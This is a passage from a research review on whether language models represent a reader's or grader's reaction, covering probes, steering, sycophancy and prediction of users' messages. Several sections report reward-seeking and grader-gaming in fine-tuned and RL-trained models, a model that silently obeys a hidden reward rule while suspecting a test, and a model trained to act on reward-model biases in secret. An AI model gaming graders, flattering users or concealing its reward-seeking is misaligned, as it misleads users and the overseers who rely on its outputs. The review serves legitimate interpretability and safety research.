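The study also shows that the models' activations contained information about human scores that the models didn't make much use of when grading. Probes could recover the human scores fairly well, but the models' own scores correlated only modestly with them (the median was 0.41). Steering along the direction that best predicted human scores raised the models' own scores by 0.13 points on average, less than steering along the directions for individual criteria did.

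### Predicting a judge's verdict

Models can also predict in words how a judge will rate their answers. In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to predict, before answering a question, whether another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, would rate their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The questions came from five datasets covering medicine, factual trivia, competition maths, scientific programming and university exams. The researchers tested only these stated predictions and didn't read activations.

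Large models, especially those that reason before answering, often predicted the judge's grades fairly well. Small ones typically did no better than guessing, and sometimes did worse. Some of them improved a lot when given a "report card" in the prompt that listed the model's most common grade on each dataset, or when fine-tuned on their past grades. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by an average of 52 percentage points for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 but lowered it by 2 for MobileLLM, which is about the same size.

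The report card's success suggests that a model can predict the judge's grades with little information about the judge. If a model identifies a question as competition maths and the card lists "bad" for competition maths, it can predict "bad" and usually be right. Fine-tuning could teach it the same shortcut. The judge also graded all 11 models' answers to a question side by side, so a grade could depend on answers that the predicting model was not given.

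### Raters with opposite tastes

The trouble with all of these scores is that graders mostly agree about what is good. A rater's score can be written as

score = q(r) + tⱼ(r)

where q(r) is the quality that nearly every rater would recognise in reply r, and tⱼ(r) is the taste of rater j. If q varies much more than t, a probe that detects only q will predict every rater's scores well.

Raters with opposite tastes would make this shortcut fail. Suppose one rater likes warm replies and dislikes blunt ones, and another is the reverse. The context describes one of them, and the researchers supply the reply so that the model can't adapt it to the rater. They then read the activations at the reply's last token.

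| | Warm reply | Blunt reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rater who likes warmth | Approves | Disapproves |
| Rater who likes bluntness | Disapproves | Approves |

If a probe's reading is the sum of one number for the reply and another for the rater, its readings for the two "approves" cells have the same total as those for the two "disapproves" cells, because each pair contains each reply once and each rater once. When all four cells are equally common, the probe's AUROC is exactly 0.5, however accurately it detects warmth and which rater is reading. To do better, a probe must use something in the activations that depends on how this rater responds to this reply.

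A probe could still pass by matching words in the description to words in the reply, so it should be tested on preferences that were absent from its training data, for example on length after training on warmth. A description of what a rater likes also works rather like an instruction, so a probe might detect whether the reply follows instructions. To tell these apart, the user should sometimes ask for the opposite of what the rater likes.

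*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a research post on Gemma-3-27B, ran a similar test on the model's own preferences. It had the model choose between pairs of tasks and used the choices to compute a preference score for each of 10,000 tasks. A linear probe on the model's activations for single tasks predicted the scores of new tasks with a correlation of 0.86, or 0.82 for topics left out of training. Predictions from an embedding of the task's text reached only 0.35 on those topics. When a system prompt told the model that it loved or hated a topic such as cheese, the probe's readings for tasks on that topic shifted along with the model's choices (r = 0.95).

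So the probe detects more than the subject of a task. But it did much worse with the most extreme reversal, in which the model played a sadist and liked harmful requests best. There, the probe's correlation with the model's preferences was −0.16. Steering along the probe's direction shifted choices by about 17%, and only on pairs of tasks where the model was already undecided. These preferences are about which task to do, and the model's opinion of a reply it has just written could be quite different.

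For graders, the closest experiment is by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a certain coding style while another authority (the user, the developer or a law) prefers the alternative. The other copy read the reverse. The measure is

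grader gap = P(style | grader wants it, other authority doesn't) − P(style | other authority wants it, grader doesn't)

A model that writes good code by its own standards would have a gap of zero, because the two copies would use the style equally often. Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The gap grew as training continued, while the gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed small. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit flaws in its reward, the gap for one style was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original. OpenAI has also found that its models reason more about how a task is rewarded or graded as reinforcement learning continues.

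This is good evidence that beliefs about a grader can affect what a model writes, separately from its sense of quality. However, the evidence is behavioural, and the documents in at least one of the pairings described automatic graders. Nobody appears to have run identical replies through both copies and probed for the expected score, which is the obvious next step. The style with the higher reading in one copy should have the lower reading in the other.

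### Agreement and praise

A forecast of the user's satisfaction would be most useful to a model that flatters. Researchers call such behaviour sycophancy, and Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, separated three behaviours that people might put down to a single wish to please:

| Behaviour | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Sycophantic agreement | The user says 18 − 12 is 5, and the model agrees |
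| Genuine agreement | The user says 18 − 12 is 6, and the model agrees |
| Sycophantic praise | The model calls the user brilliant |

The study used simple arithmetic and factual questions, keeping only those that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion. It computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour. In Qwen3-30B, an open chat model, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were nearly identical in the early layers (cosine similarity 0.99) and almost unrelated by layer 25 (0.07). The praise direction was nearly orthogonal to both throughout.

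Steering along each direction changed one behaviour almost independently of the others. Steering towards sycophantic agreement raised its rate by 17 percentage points on average across layers and changed the rates of the other behaviours by about 1 point at most. The effects were less separate in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering towards praise changed its rate by 39 points and that of another behaviour by 8.

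These results are evidence against a single "please the user" direction that produces both flattery and false agreement, but they don't exclude a forecast earlier in the computation that feeds into both. The directions are poor candidates for such a forecast. Vennemeyer and colleagues read them from replies that already contained the agreement or praise, so they may represent properties of the reply r. Also, a user who is wrong about 18 − 12 probably enjoys hearing "you're right" as much as one who is correct, so a forecast of the user's pleasure should be similar in both cases, but the model's activations separate the two kinds of agreement from the middle layers on.

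More recent work suggests that sycophancy can arise without a forecast of the user's reaction. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that the user's stated opinion enters the vector at the last token of the prompt early on and biases the model as it retrieves an answer. Disabling the responsible attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) made the model much less sycophantic, with little effect on its factual accuracy. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the original answer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) likewise found that the most steerable heads attend to the user's disagreement. In both studies the heads respond to what the user has already said, so they are evidence about S₀ at most.

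### From "reward" to "penalty"

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the most direct intervention on a model's representation of reward. They used natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a written description and back, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In their experiment, the user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt contained a short formula that gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers and nothing for odd ones. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

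The descriptions of its activations did mention it. They included the rule that even numbers earn a reward, a suspicion that the conversation was a test, and both possible answers. The rule was especially clear at one token, the bracket that closes the formula, so the researchers intervened there:

1. They generated a description of the activation at that token and changed "reward" to "penalty" wherever it appeared.
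2. They turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations and subtracted one from the other. The average over five descriptions gave the steering vector.
3. They added this vector to the model's activation at that token only, at various strengths, and let the model answer.
4. They repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions, and compared it with adding a random vector.

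The edited vector made odd answers much more common, and had a stronger effect than a random vector. The model still always answered with a number, so the steering hadn't just scrambled its output. This result is more informative than the earlier change of a rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", where the edit contained the word the researchers wanted to see. The edit in this experiment contained nothing in favour of odd numbers, so the model had to combine the altered rule with the user's request.

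The share of even answers depended heavily on the size of the stated reward and on small details of the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the setup a toy setting, and they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Even if the result holds up, it shows only that a model represented a stated rule and acted on it. The rule was in the prompt and concerned a formula, so applying it required no idea of what anyone believes or feels. The intervention also came before the model had read the user's request. Without such a rule, a model forecasting a grader's reaction would have to infer from other evidence what the grader will think of a particular reply. The same method produced descriptions of unwritten reasoning about a grader in Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, during its training. Højmark and colleagues also cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations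 that detected awareness of grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Neither observation establishes that the model forecast a particular verdict.

### How far to trust the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often the descriptions contain invented details by having another model extract the checkable claims and compare them with the text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and this share stayed roughly flat as training continued. False claims were usually related to the text. For example, one description of a passage about Korean history named a Korean chronicle that the passage never mentions. Deleting a true claim tended to worsen the reconstructed activation more than deleting a false one did, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

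This matters more for predictions about readers than for most topics. Reading a text is enough to check whether it mentions a chronicle, but not whether the model expected the user to be pleased. The network that writes the descriptions is a full language model, so it could infer a likely reaction instead of reading it from the activations. Its training also began with summaries by another model, which had been asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about", and this may encourage descriptions that sound like thoughts. The descriptions can also miss things. In one test, the model wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, but the descriptions of neighbouring tokens showed no sign of that suspicion.

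Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a bias towards chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to act on 47 of them in secret. These biases are arbitrary, so recognising good writing wouldn't lead a model to act on them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of this model's activations often mentioned reward-model biases, especially at the token just before the reply, even for unrelated prompts.

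That is where an expectation about a scorer ought to appear. But the network that writes the descriptions started as a copy of the same model, so it had also learned from the invented documents and might have supplied the biases from that training. Running it on activations from an ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5, which was not trained on the documents, would help test this. If the biases still appeared in the descriptions, they would be coming from the network that writes them.

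## Ordinary prediction of the reader's next message

Suppose a probe's reading at the end of a reply shows which readers will be pleased, and the probe isn't just detecting the reader's earlier mood or the reply's warmth or general quality. The model may still have that information simply because it learned to predict text, and pleased people write different messages from hurt ones, so the information helps it predict the reader's next message.

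### The deflationary argument

The argument accepts that the information is there but reduces what the finding means:

1. Training rewards a model for predicting the message that follows a reply.
2. What the reader writes depends partly on S₁, the reader's state after the reply.
3. A good predictor of the message therefore encodes whatever about S₁ affects the text.
4. So anyone should expect to find S₁ in the activations from prediction alone, and finding it is no evidence that the model represents its own effect on the reader.

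In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model called UserLM-8b to write the user's side of real conversations with ChatGPT. Writing a convincing next message requires some estimate of whether the user liked the last reply. A satisfaction probe might therefore work as well on UserLM-8b as on an assistant, even though UserLM-8b never writes replies and so has no effect on a reader to represent.

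The steps aren't equally well supported. Pretraining rewards predicting the next message, though developers often mask the user's tokens in later training. What people write depends on how they feel, but sometimes only slightly, as the private notes in *ThoughtTrace* showed. The step from good prediction to encoding S₁ is the weakest, since patterns in the text may often be enough to predict the message. Even a model that encodes S₁ might work out the reader's reaction only once the user's turn has begun, which is too late for a probe on the reply to find it.

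### What prediction gives no reason to encode

Statisticians call a summary of some data sufficient for a prediction if the rest of the data wouldn't improve that prediction. Let F be all the text that follows the reply, starting with the next message U. A summary T of the context and the reply is sufficient for F if

P(F | c, r) = P(F | T(c, r))

A model that retains T can discard everything else about c and r without predicting F any worse. If two conversations lead to the same forecast of F, a sufficient summary can be the same for both, even if one reader is probably miserable and the other is probably delighted.

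In an invented example, two writers receive the same criticism of their stories. Judging by their conversations, one has an 80% chance of being hurt and the other a 10% chance. If both will write "thanks" and leave regardless of how they feel, telling them apart does not improve the model's predictions. If instead hurt writers complain 5% of the time and other writers never do, the chance of a complaint is 4% for the first writer and 0.5% for the second. When writers like these two are equally common, tracking who is likely to be hurt lowers the model's average loss by only about 0.008 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) per conversation, compared with predicting 2.25% for everyone.

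The deflationary argument therefore covers only the parts of S₁ that affect later text, but the effect may appear after the next message. A hurt writer may say "thanks" now and stop sharing drafts an hour later, and a model that had discarded information about the hurt would predict the later messages slightly worse.

### Belief states

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether small transformers keep information that makes no difference to the next token but matters later. A "belief state" here is an ideal observer's probability distribution over the hidden states of the process that produces the text. The term does not refer to a reader's beliefs, although the observer could be uncertain about a reader's state.

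One of their examples is a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. An observer who has just seen "01" knows that the next digit is random and the one after it is 0. An observer who has seen only "10" doesn't know where in the pattern the process is. For this observer, too, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the digit after it is 0 with probability 1/4. The two observers therefore make the same prediction about the next digit but need different information to predict the one after it.

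After each new token x, the observer updates the belief state η by Bayes' rule:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

Entry (i, j) of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The 1 is a column of ones, so dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

In the main test of this idea, Shai and colleagues used a process with 36 belief states, many of which give identical next-token predictions. They trained a transformer on its output and fitted a linear regression from the activations to the ideal observer's belief states. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). So the transformer kept distinctions that it didn't need to predict the next token. The regression worked only when the activations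 from all layers were joined together, so a probe on one layer could miss information of this kind.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this in a recurrent network, which stores all its information about the past in one state. If that state loses something relevant to the future, the network can't recover it. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication is much less obvious for transformers, which can attend to earlier tokens again. A chat model, for instance, can attend to the whole reply when the user's turn begins.

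They also suggest how the framework applies to people. If the training data contain many users, a good predictor has to infer from the conversation which kind of user is writing and what state they are in. On this view, the user attributes that other researchers have found in chat models are a by-product of prediction.

These experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and vocabularies of two or three tokens. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) came closer to real language. Jerpelea arranged eight unrelated directions in a ring and steered a 2-billion-parameter model along one of them as it wrote ordinary text, moving to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. A new 110-million-parameter model then learned from the text alone. A linear probe on the new model's activations recovered an ideal observer's beliefs about the active direction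 with an R² of 0.49. The probe identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer.

Much of that success came from recognising the current direction rather than knowing how the directions follow one another. A control model trained on text where the steering jumped to any direction at random still reached an R² of 0.41. The hidden variable was also fairly easy to learn, although its effect on the text was subtle. Each token provided about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about it, roughly 6 to 13 times as much as the occasional complaint provides in a whole conversation with one of the two writers.

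Evidence from a large model trained on natural text is more limited. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched one layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open model, for groups of features arranged like a probability distribution over three or more states. In 5 of the 13 candidates, the whole arrangement predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Only one of those 5 also responded well to steering, and it seems to track grammatical person (I, you, they). The other candidates involved features of the text such as formality and sentence structure. None was about what a reader thinks or feels, and Levinson calls the results preliminary.

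### How far ahead the activations reach

A reply can run to hundreds of tokens. Midway through, the model is predicting the next token of the reply, and the user's next message is still far away. Should we expect the activations at that point to contain any information about that message?

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two ways activations can come to hold information about later text. In pre-caching, the model computes information only because it will help predict later tokens. Breadcrumbs are information that the model computes to predict the next token and that also happens to help later. An estimate of the reader's feelings would be a breadcrumb if it helped the model choose the next word of a tactful reply. It would be pre-cached if its only use were to predict the reader's next message.

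In ordinary training, the loss at a later token also adjusts how the model computes its activations at earlier tokens, because attention uses those activations. Wu and colleagues blocked this influence in what they call myopic training, so that each position learned only to predict its own next token. If a myopic model has a higher loss than an ordinary one, the difference shows how much pre-caching helps.

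They designed their artificial task to make pre-caching worthwhile. The model occasionally had to output a sum of ten values, each calculated from an earlier input. Even when it had to do this at only 1% of positions, so that any one value had about a 90% chance of never being needed, ordinary models calculated the values in advance. Myopic models did hardly better than always answering zero. Training can therefore make a model prepare for a rare event if the preparation is hard to do at the last moment.

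The result was different for natural language. With a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), the loss was 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A model that couldn't use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model still got about 94% of the benefit of context, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest that Wu and colleagues tested (2.8 billion parameters). But their training sequences were only 64 tokens long, shorter than many replies, so the results provide little evidence about whether models prepare for a user's next message.

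In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) repeated the comparison with tiny models trained on children's stories. Blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a much larger gap than in GPT-2, but the models still learned parts of speech and sentence structure about as well. The researchers also found that in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, features that mainly affected later predictions were less useful than others for predicting tokens up to five places ahead. They consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, because pre-cached features should have been especially useful for predicting later tokens.

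A probe that predicts later text doesn't show that the model is planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs the even numbers in order. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, though counting requires no plan. The paper's stricter definition requires a representation that makes the model produce a particular later word and also shapes the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The largest could choose "an" over "a" because it already represented the word "accountant". When completing rhyming couplets, the models often represented a rhyme sound in advance but didn't choose the preceding words to lead to it. Planning several tokens ahead was rare even in the largest model.

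Planning did improve with model size, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than the ones tested. It also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models*, a 2025 study of how far ahead models plan, found that they planned only a short way ahead on text generated from a grammar, but further ahead on path-finding problems. All these results concern words that the model itself will write, whereas a user's next message is further away and written by someone else.

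Even at the reply's end marker, the next token to predict is usually a control token, because the chat template puts the same few between every reply and the user's next message. The model doesn't have to predict the user's first word until a few tokens later, at the end of the header that opens the user's turn. It can attend to the whole conversation from there, so a forecast of the message could appear at the header without being readable at the end marker. A researcher who finds nothing at the end marker should check the header before concluding that the model makes no forecast.

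Reinforcement learning could reward looking ahead more than pretraining does. During pretraining, the correct next token always comes from the data, so a model is penalized little for preparing badly for it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models may face more pressure to plan when they train on their own output, because they have to continue from their own mistakes. If the reward also depends on how a conversation turns out, anticipating the reader's reaction can increase it even when the model isn't trained to predict the reader's words. The deflationary argument doesn't cover a forecast learned this way, because the forecast would come from the reward rather than from predicting text.

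### Concepts learned elsewhere

Like pre-caching, parameter sharing can make a feature appear where it doesn't help predict the next token. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so something it learns at one position can also activate at another. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. They divide the training signal behind a feature at a given position into a direct part (from predicting the next token there), a pre-cached part (from later tokens that attend to that position) and a shared part (from everything else).

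Researchers tested the idea on a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. At any point in a game, some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. Linear probes recovered the state of these squares better than chance, but less well than that of relevant squares. For the irrelevant squares, the direct part of the signal was indistinguishable from zero, while the pre-cached and shared parts were positive. This explains why the model represents these squares at all, but less well than relevant ones.

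Hidden feelings could work in a similar way. Characters in novels often thank someone politely while the narrator explains that they are hurt, so learning about feelings that people don't express would help a model predict fiction. The directions for deflected emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that at least one chat model has concepts of this kind. These concepts could activate in a chat with a polite writer who is hurt, even if the hurt never affects a word of the conversation.

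The deflationary argument can account for this as a result of prediction somewhere in the training data, rather than prediction of this particular user. That version explains less, because fiction can explain why a model has a concept of hidden hurt, but an accurate reading for one writer and one reply also requires the model to apply the concept correctly to them. The broader argument is also harder to refute, because almost any human reaction appears somewhere in the training data.

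### Chat models writing the user's turn

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, tested whether chat models still predict what users will write. They used 11 open models: eight from the Qwen3.5 family, two gpt-oss models and GLM-4.7. Each model answered a benchmark question. The researchers then added the tokens that open a user turn and let the same model continue, without telling it to play a user.

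Another language model judged whether the resulting message was a genuine follow-up, meaning that it reacted to or built on something in the conversation. Human annotators who didn't see the judge's decisions made the same ones in 90.5% of cases (kappa 0.73).

At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, genuine follow-ups were rare. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the Qwen3.5 models' accuracy rose from 42% for the smallest to 97% for the largest, but none wrote genuine follow-ups more than 1% of the time, and five of the eight wrote none. Some models wrote them more often on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Qwen3.5-9B reached 13%.

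Sampling at temperature 1, which draws tokens according to the model's own probabilities, gave much higher rates. Qwen3.5-27B's rate rose from 0 to 22% on GSM8K and from 1.5 to 36% on GPQA Diamond. The two gpt-oss models were less consistent. The larger stayed at 0.1% on GSM8K, while the smaller reached 47% on GPQA Diamond.

Temperature 1 is the fairer test of prediction because a forecast of the next message is a distribution over many possible messages, and the most likely one may not be typical. There are thousands of ways to ask about an answer but only one way to repeat the question word for word, so the repeated question could be the most likely message even if follow-ups were more likely overall. Even at temperature 1, however, 78% of the messages from Qwen3.5-27B on GSM8K were not follow-ups.

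The families failed in different ways. Qwen3.5 models repeated the original prompt in 78.5% of their user turns. The gpt-oss models mostly kept writing as the assistant (70.2%), and GLM-4.7 often wrote planning notes (43.0%). The Qwen3.5 figure covers only 5,612 messages, as many as two models would produce on the five benchmarks, so it may not describe all eight models.

The follow-up rate can understate how good the predictions are, because the judge counted an unrelated new task as a failure, and someone who has just received a correct answer to a maths problem may well leave or ask about something else. But new tasks made up only about 1% of the messages, and people don't usually respond to an answer by pasting the same question again.

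Shekkizhar and colleagues then changed the reply to see whether the user's turn would change. In one test they cut off at least the last quarter of the reply, and in another they added a general question, such as "What do you think?", to the end. The table gives the percentage of genuine follow-ups before and after each change.

| Change to the reply | Benchmark | Qwen3.5-27B | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-4.7 |
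| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End cut off | GSM8K | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 24.2 | 1.0 → 55.0 |
| End cut off | GPQA Diamond | 1.0 → 1.0 | 20.7 → 65.7 | 2.0 → 39.4 |
| Question added | IFBench (following instructions) | 1.0 → 0.0 | 1.3 → 25.7 | 4.7 → 5.0 |

gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 use the reply when they write the user's turn. Adding a question to the reply changed the wording of 99% of GLM-4.7's user turns, though few of them became follow-ups. It changed only 6% of the turns from Qwen3.5-27B, which mostly repeated the prompt whatever the reply contained.

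Smaller effects are less reliable because some of the published starting rates are inconsistent. For gpt-oss-20b on GPQA Diamond, one table lists 1.0% and another 20.7%, so its 18.7% after the cut may not be an increase. A cut-off reply is also an easy case, because "Complete your answer" is a sensible response to half a sentence and a model can produce it without estimating what anyone thinks or feels.

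Training can raise the rates considerably. Shekkizhar and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on about 5,000 examples of collaborative conversations about maths problems, computing the loss only on the assistant's turns. The rate of genuine follow-ups rose from 1% to 48% on IFBench and from 2% to 46% on GPQA Diamond, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 63% to 40%. A version trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for how well whole conversations went, kept its accuracy, but its follow-up rates rose less, to 10% on IFBench and 9% on GPQA Diamond.

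### Lost or only hidden

These results have two possible explanations. Chat training may have weakened the model's ability to predict users. If so, a reaction that a probe finds in the model's activations would be hard to attribute to a forecast of the next message. It might instead be a concept left over from pretraining or an effect of reinforcement learning from people's ratings. Alternatively, the model may still be able to predict users but treat the header of a user turn as the start of a new conversation. The deflationary argument would then apply fully, even if the model writes poor user turns.

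The training result is good evidence that the ability was at least partly hidden, because about 5,000 examples, with no loss computed on the user's words, seem too few to teach a model from scratch how users respond. Context also matters. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with the real user's last message removed, Qwen3.5-2B wrote genuine follow-ups 37% of the time before any extra training. Many developers may train mostly on single questions and answers, after which the natural next message is a new question.

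Naous and colleagues measured prediction more directly when they developed UserLM-8b. They computed each model's perplexity on real users' messages, which for a message of N tokens is

exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | c, r, u₁ … uᵢ₋₁))

On messages from WildChat, a large collection of ChatGPT conversations, the pretrained version of Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 98 and the chat version 26. UserLM-8b, which started from the pretrained version, reached 5.6. A perplexity of 26 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 26 equally likely tokens.

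The pretrained version of Llama may have scored much worse than the chat version at predicting users simply because it was unfamiliar with the format. A smaller pretrained Llama, with 1 billion parameters, had a perplexity of only 38, which would be odd if perplexity here mainly reflected knowledge of people. On the PRISM conversations, adding a short summary of what the user wanted brought the pretrained and chat versions of the 8B model close together (41 and 36).

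When perplexity is measured, the model also receives the start of each message before it predicts the rest. Once a user has typed "Thanks, I'll fix the", the next word is fairly easy to guess. A model can therefore have a decent perplexity even if it predicts the user's message poorly at the end of its own reply.

Other results from the same study suggest that chat training damages a model's ability to predict users. User models trained from a pretrained checkpoint predicted users better than those trained from a chat model, even after training on more than 340,000 conversations. Among those that started from chat models, the larger one did worse, with a perplexity of 27 compared with 18. If chat training only hid the ability, that much retraining should have restored most of it.

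Chat models also make recognisable mistakes when explicitly asked to play a user. Naous and colleagues found that the models slipped back into the assistant's role in 20 to 60% of conversations designed to test this. The models also rarely ended a conversation when the real user had, which would make them bad at predicting when a reader won't reply. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* notes that role-playing models also tend to be too cooperative. A forecast with these faults would make readers seem easier to please than they are.

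Chat models probably keep much of their ability to predict users, but it becomes less accurate and their default output often hides it. How much they keep seems to differ between model families. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that a model could represent the conversation well and still write only repeated prompts, and they suggest probing activations for the content of the next turn. Until someone does this for a given model, the probability it assigns to real users' messages is a better guide to its predictions than the message it writes at temperature 0.

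## Experiments that separate a predicted state from a predicted message

To test whether a chat model predicts a reader's state in addition to the reader's next message, researchers need the reader's private report of how they felt after a reply, the model's activations at the end of that reply, and the model's prediction of what the reader would write. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to combine all three.

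*BoRP* (2026) estimates users' satisfaction with a whole session from a language model's activations. Its estimates agreed with human judgements better than those of a leading general-purpose model did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80 compared with 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the text of a session includes the user's response to every reply except the last, so the activations can reflect thanks and complaints the user has already written rather than a prediction of how the user will react.

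Other studies have done only parts of this kind of experiment. Kirin probed activations for which of two replies a person preferred, but didn't compare the probe with a forecast of the person's next message. Jin and colleagues collected private reactions but didn't read activations. Shekkizhar and colleagues generated next messages, but for benchmark questions where no one was reading the replies.

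### Labels from readers

The PRISM dataset already contains labels for such an experiment. In it, people rated 68,371 replies to their own prompts before writing their next message. Kirk and colleagues collected these ratings in late 2023, so the chat models that wrote the replies are long out of date. Researchers can still run the old conversations through a current open model and probe its activations, because a transformer computes the same activations for a reply whether it generated the reply or received it as input in the assistant's turn. The drawback is that the current model might never have written some of those replies.

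These ratings aren't inferred from the reader's next message, so labeling of that kind can't explain the success of a probe trained on them. The probe could still be detecting the reader's earlier mood, the quality of the reply, or a forecast of that message.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) also provide a text baseline for PRISM in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. They had GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, predict each participant's rating from the content of the conversation. The correlation between predictions and ratings was 0.40 for individual ratings and 0.93 for averages within 63 groups, one for each combination of chat model and conversation type. A probe scored on averages like these would look almost perfect even if it only detected which chat models people liked, so it needs to be scored on individual replies.

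Kawano and colleagues also show why researchers should choose at random which replies to label. They sampled PRISM so that replies participants had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others. This biased the estimates of average satisfaction, and larger samples didn't remove the bias. A feedback button has a similar problem, because only people who feel like pressing it provide labels.

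PRISM's slider measures what people think of a reply, so labels for belief have to come from surveys. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) measured changes in belief in 171 people, most of whom had talked with a language model that was trying to persuade them. Others had control conversations, which matter because people's answers can shift when they are asked the same question twice. The persuaders changed beliefs more than the control conversations. But most of these conversations lasted several turns, and it is easiest to get a label for a single reply from a conversation with only one reply.

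Online debates provide single replies and the reader's verdict on them. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used discussions in which the person who started the thread had confirmed whether a reply changed their view. Language models asked to judge the same replies agreed only slightly with these verdicts (Cohen's kappa between 0.079 and 0.178), so they are a weak baseline for a probe. People give these verdicts in the discussion itself, so a verdict is part of the next message U as well as a report of S₁.

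People's inconsistency limits how accurately any predictor can match their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of replies again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons (73.9% if their first preference had been strong and 58.6% if it had been slight). If each choice is an independent draw from a stable preference, even a perfect predictor would match at most 80% of choices, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Kirin's linear probe, which scored 61.5% on a different dataset, should be judged against a limit of roughly this kind rather than 100%.

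### One context, several replies

If two replies follow the same context c, the reader's state before the reply, S₀, is the same for both, as are the reader's age, the topic and everything else the reader has written. Researchers can score a probe on such pairs by counting how often it gives the higher reading to the reply the reader liked better. A probe that detects only the reader's mood before the reply gives both replies the same reading, so it does no better than guessing.

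Kirin trained on 32,000 pairs of conversations and tested on 8,000 others. The two conversations in each pair are identical except for the final reply, so the result can't come from S₀, but it can easily come from the quality of the replies.

In PRISM, the replies to an opening prompt come from different chat models. Later turns offer a harder test because both replies come from the same model and differ only by chance in sampling, so recognising a model's house style would not help a probe. Kirk and colleagues found that these replies were more alike than those to the opening prompt, and that their ratings were closer together.

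However, the participants compared several replies, so a mediocre reply may have got a better rating next to three bad ones. A rating given this way isn't quite a report of S₁ after one reply. The conversation also continued only with the model that the participant had rated highest, so the rejected replies have ratings but no next message U.

Developers who train models to anticipate users face the same gap. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) describes an assistant that drafts a reply, predicts how the user would respond, and revises the draft. The user responds only to the draft the assistant finally shows. The researchers afterwards asked a simulated user how it would have responded to the discarded drafts, and trained the assistant on those answers too. Simulated answers are fine for training, but testing a probe on them would only show that one model can predict another. The simulated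 user also saw the earlier drafts and the assistant's predictions. In a clean comparison, each simulated reader would see just one reply.

With real people, the solution is to choose the reply at random. A writer who has read the criticism can't go back and read the praise as if for the first time. But if a coin decides which of the two each writer gets, the groups start out alike on average, and

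average effect = E[S₁ | praise] − E[S₁ | criticism]

where E is the average over the writers in each group.

### One reply, several readers

Keeping the reply r the same and changing the reader rules out the reply's quality as an explanation for disagreement between readers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) contains judgements of this kind. It has ten pairs of replies for each of 50 open-ended prompts, and 25 people compared each pair. Including ratings of single replies, it has 31,250 judgements.

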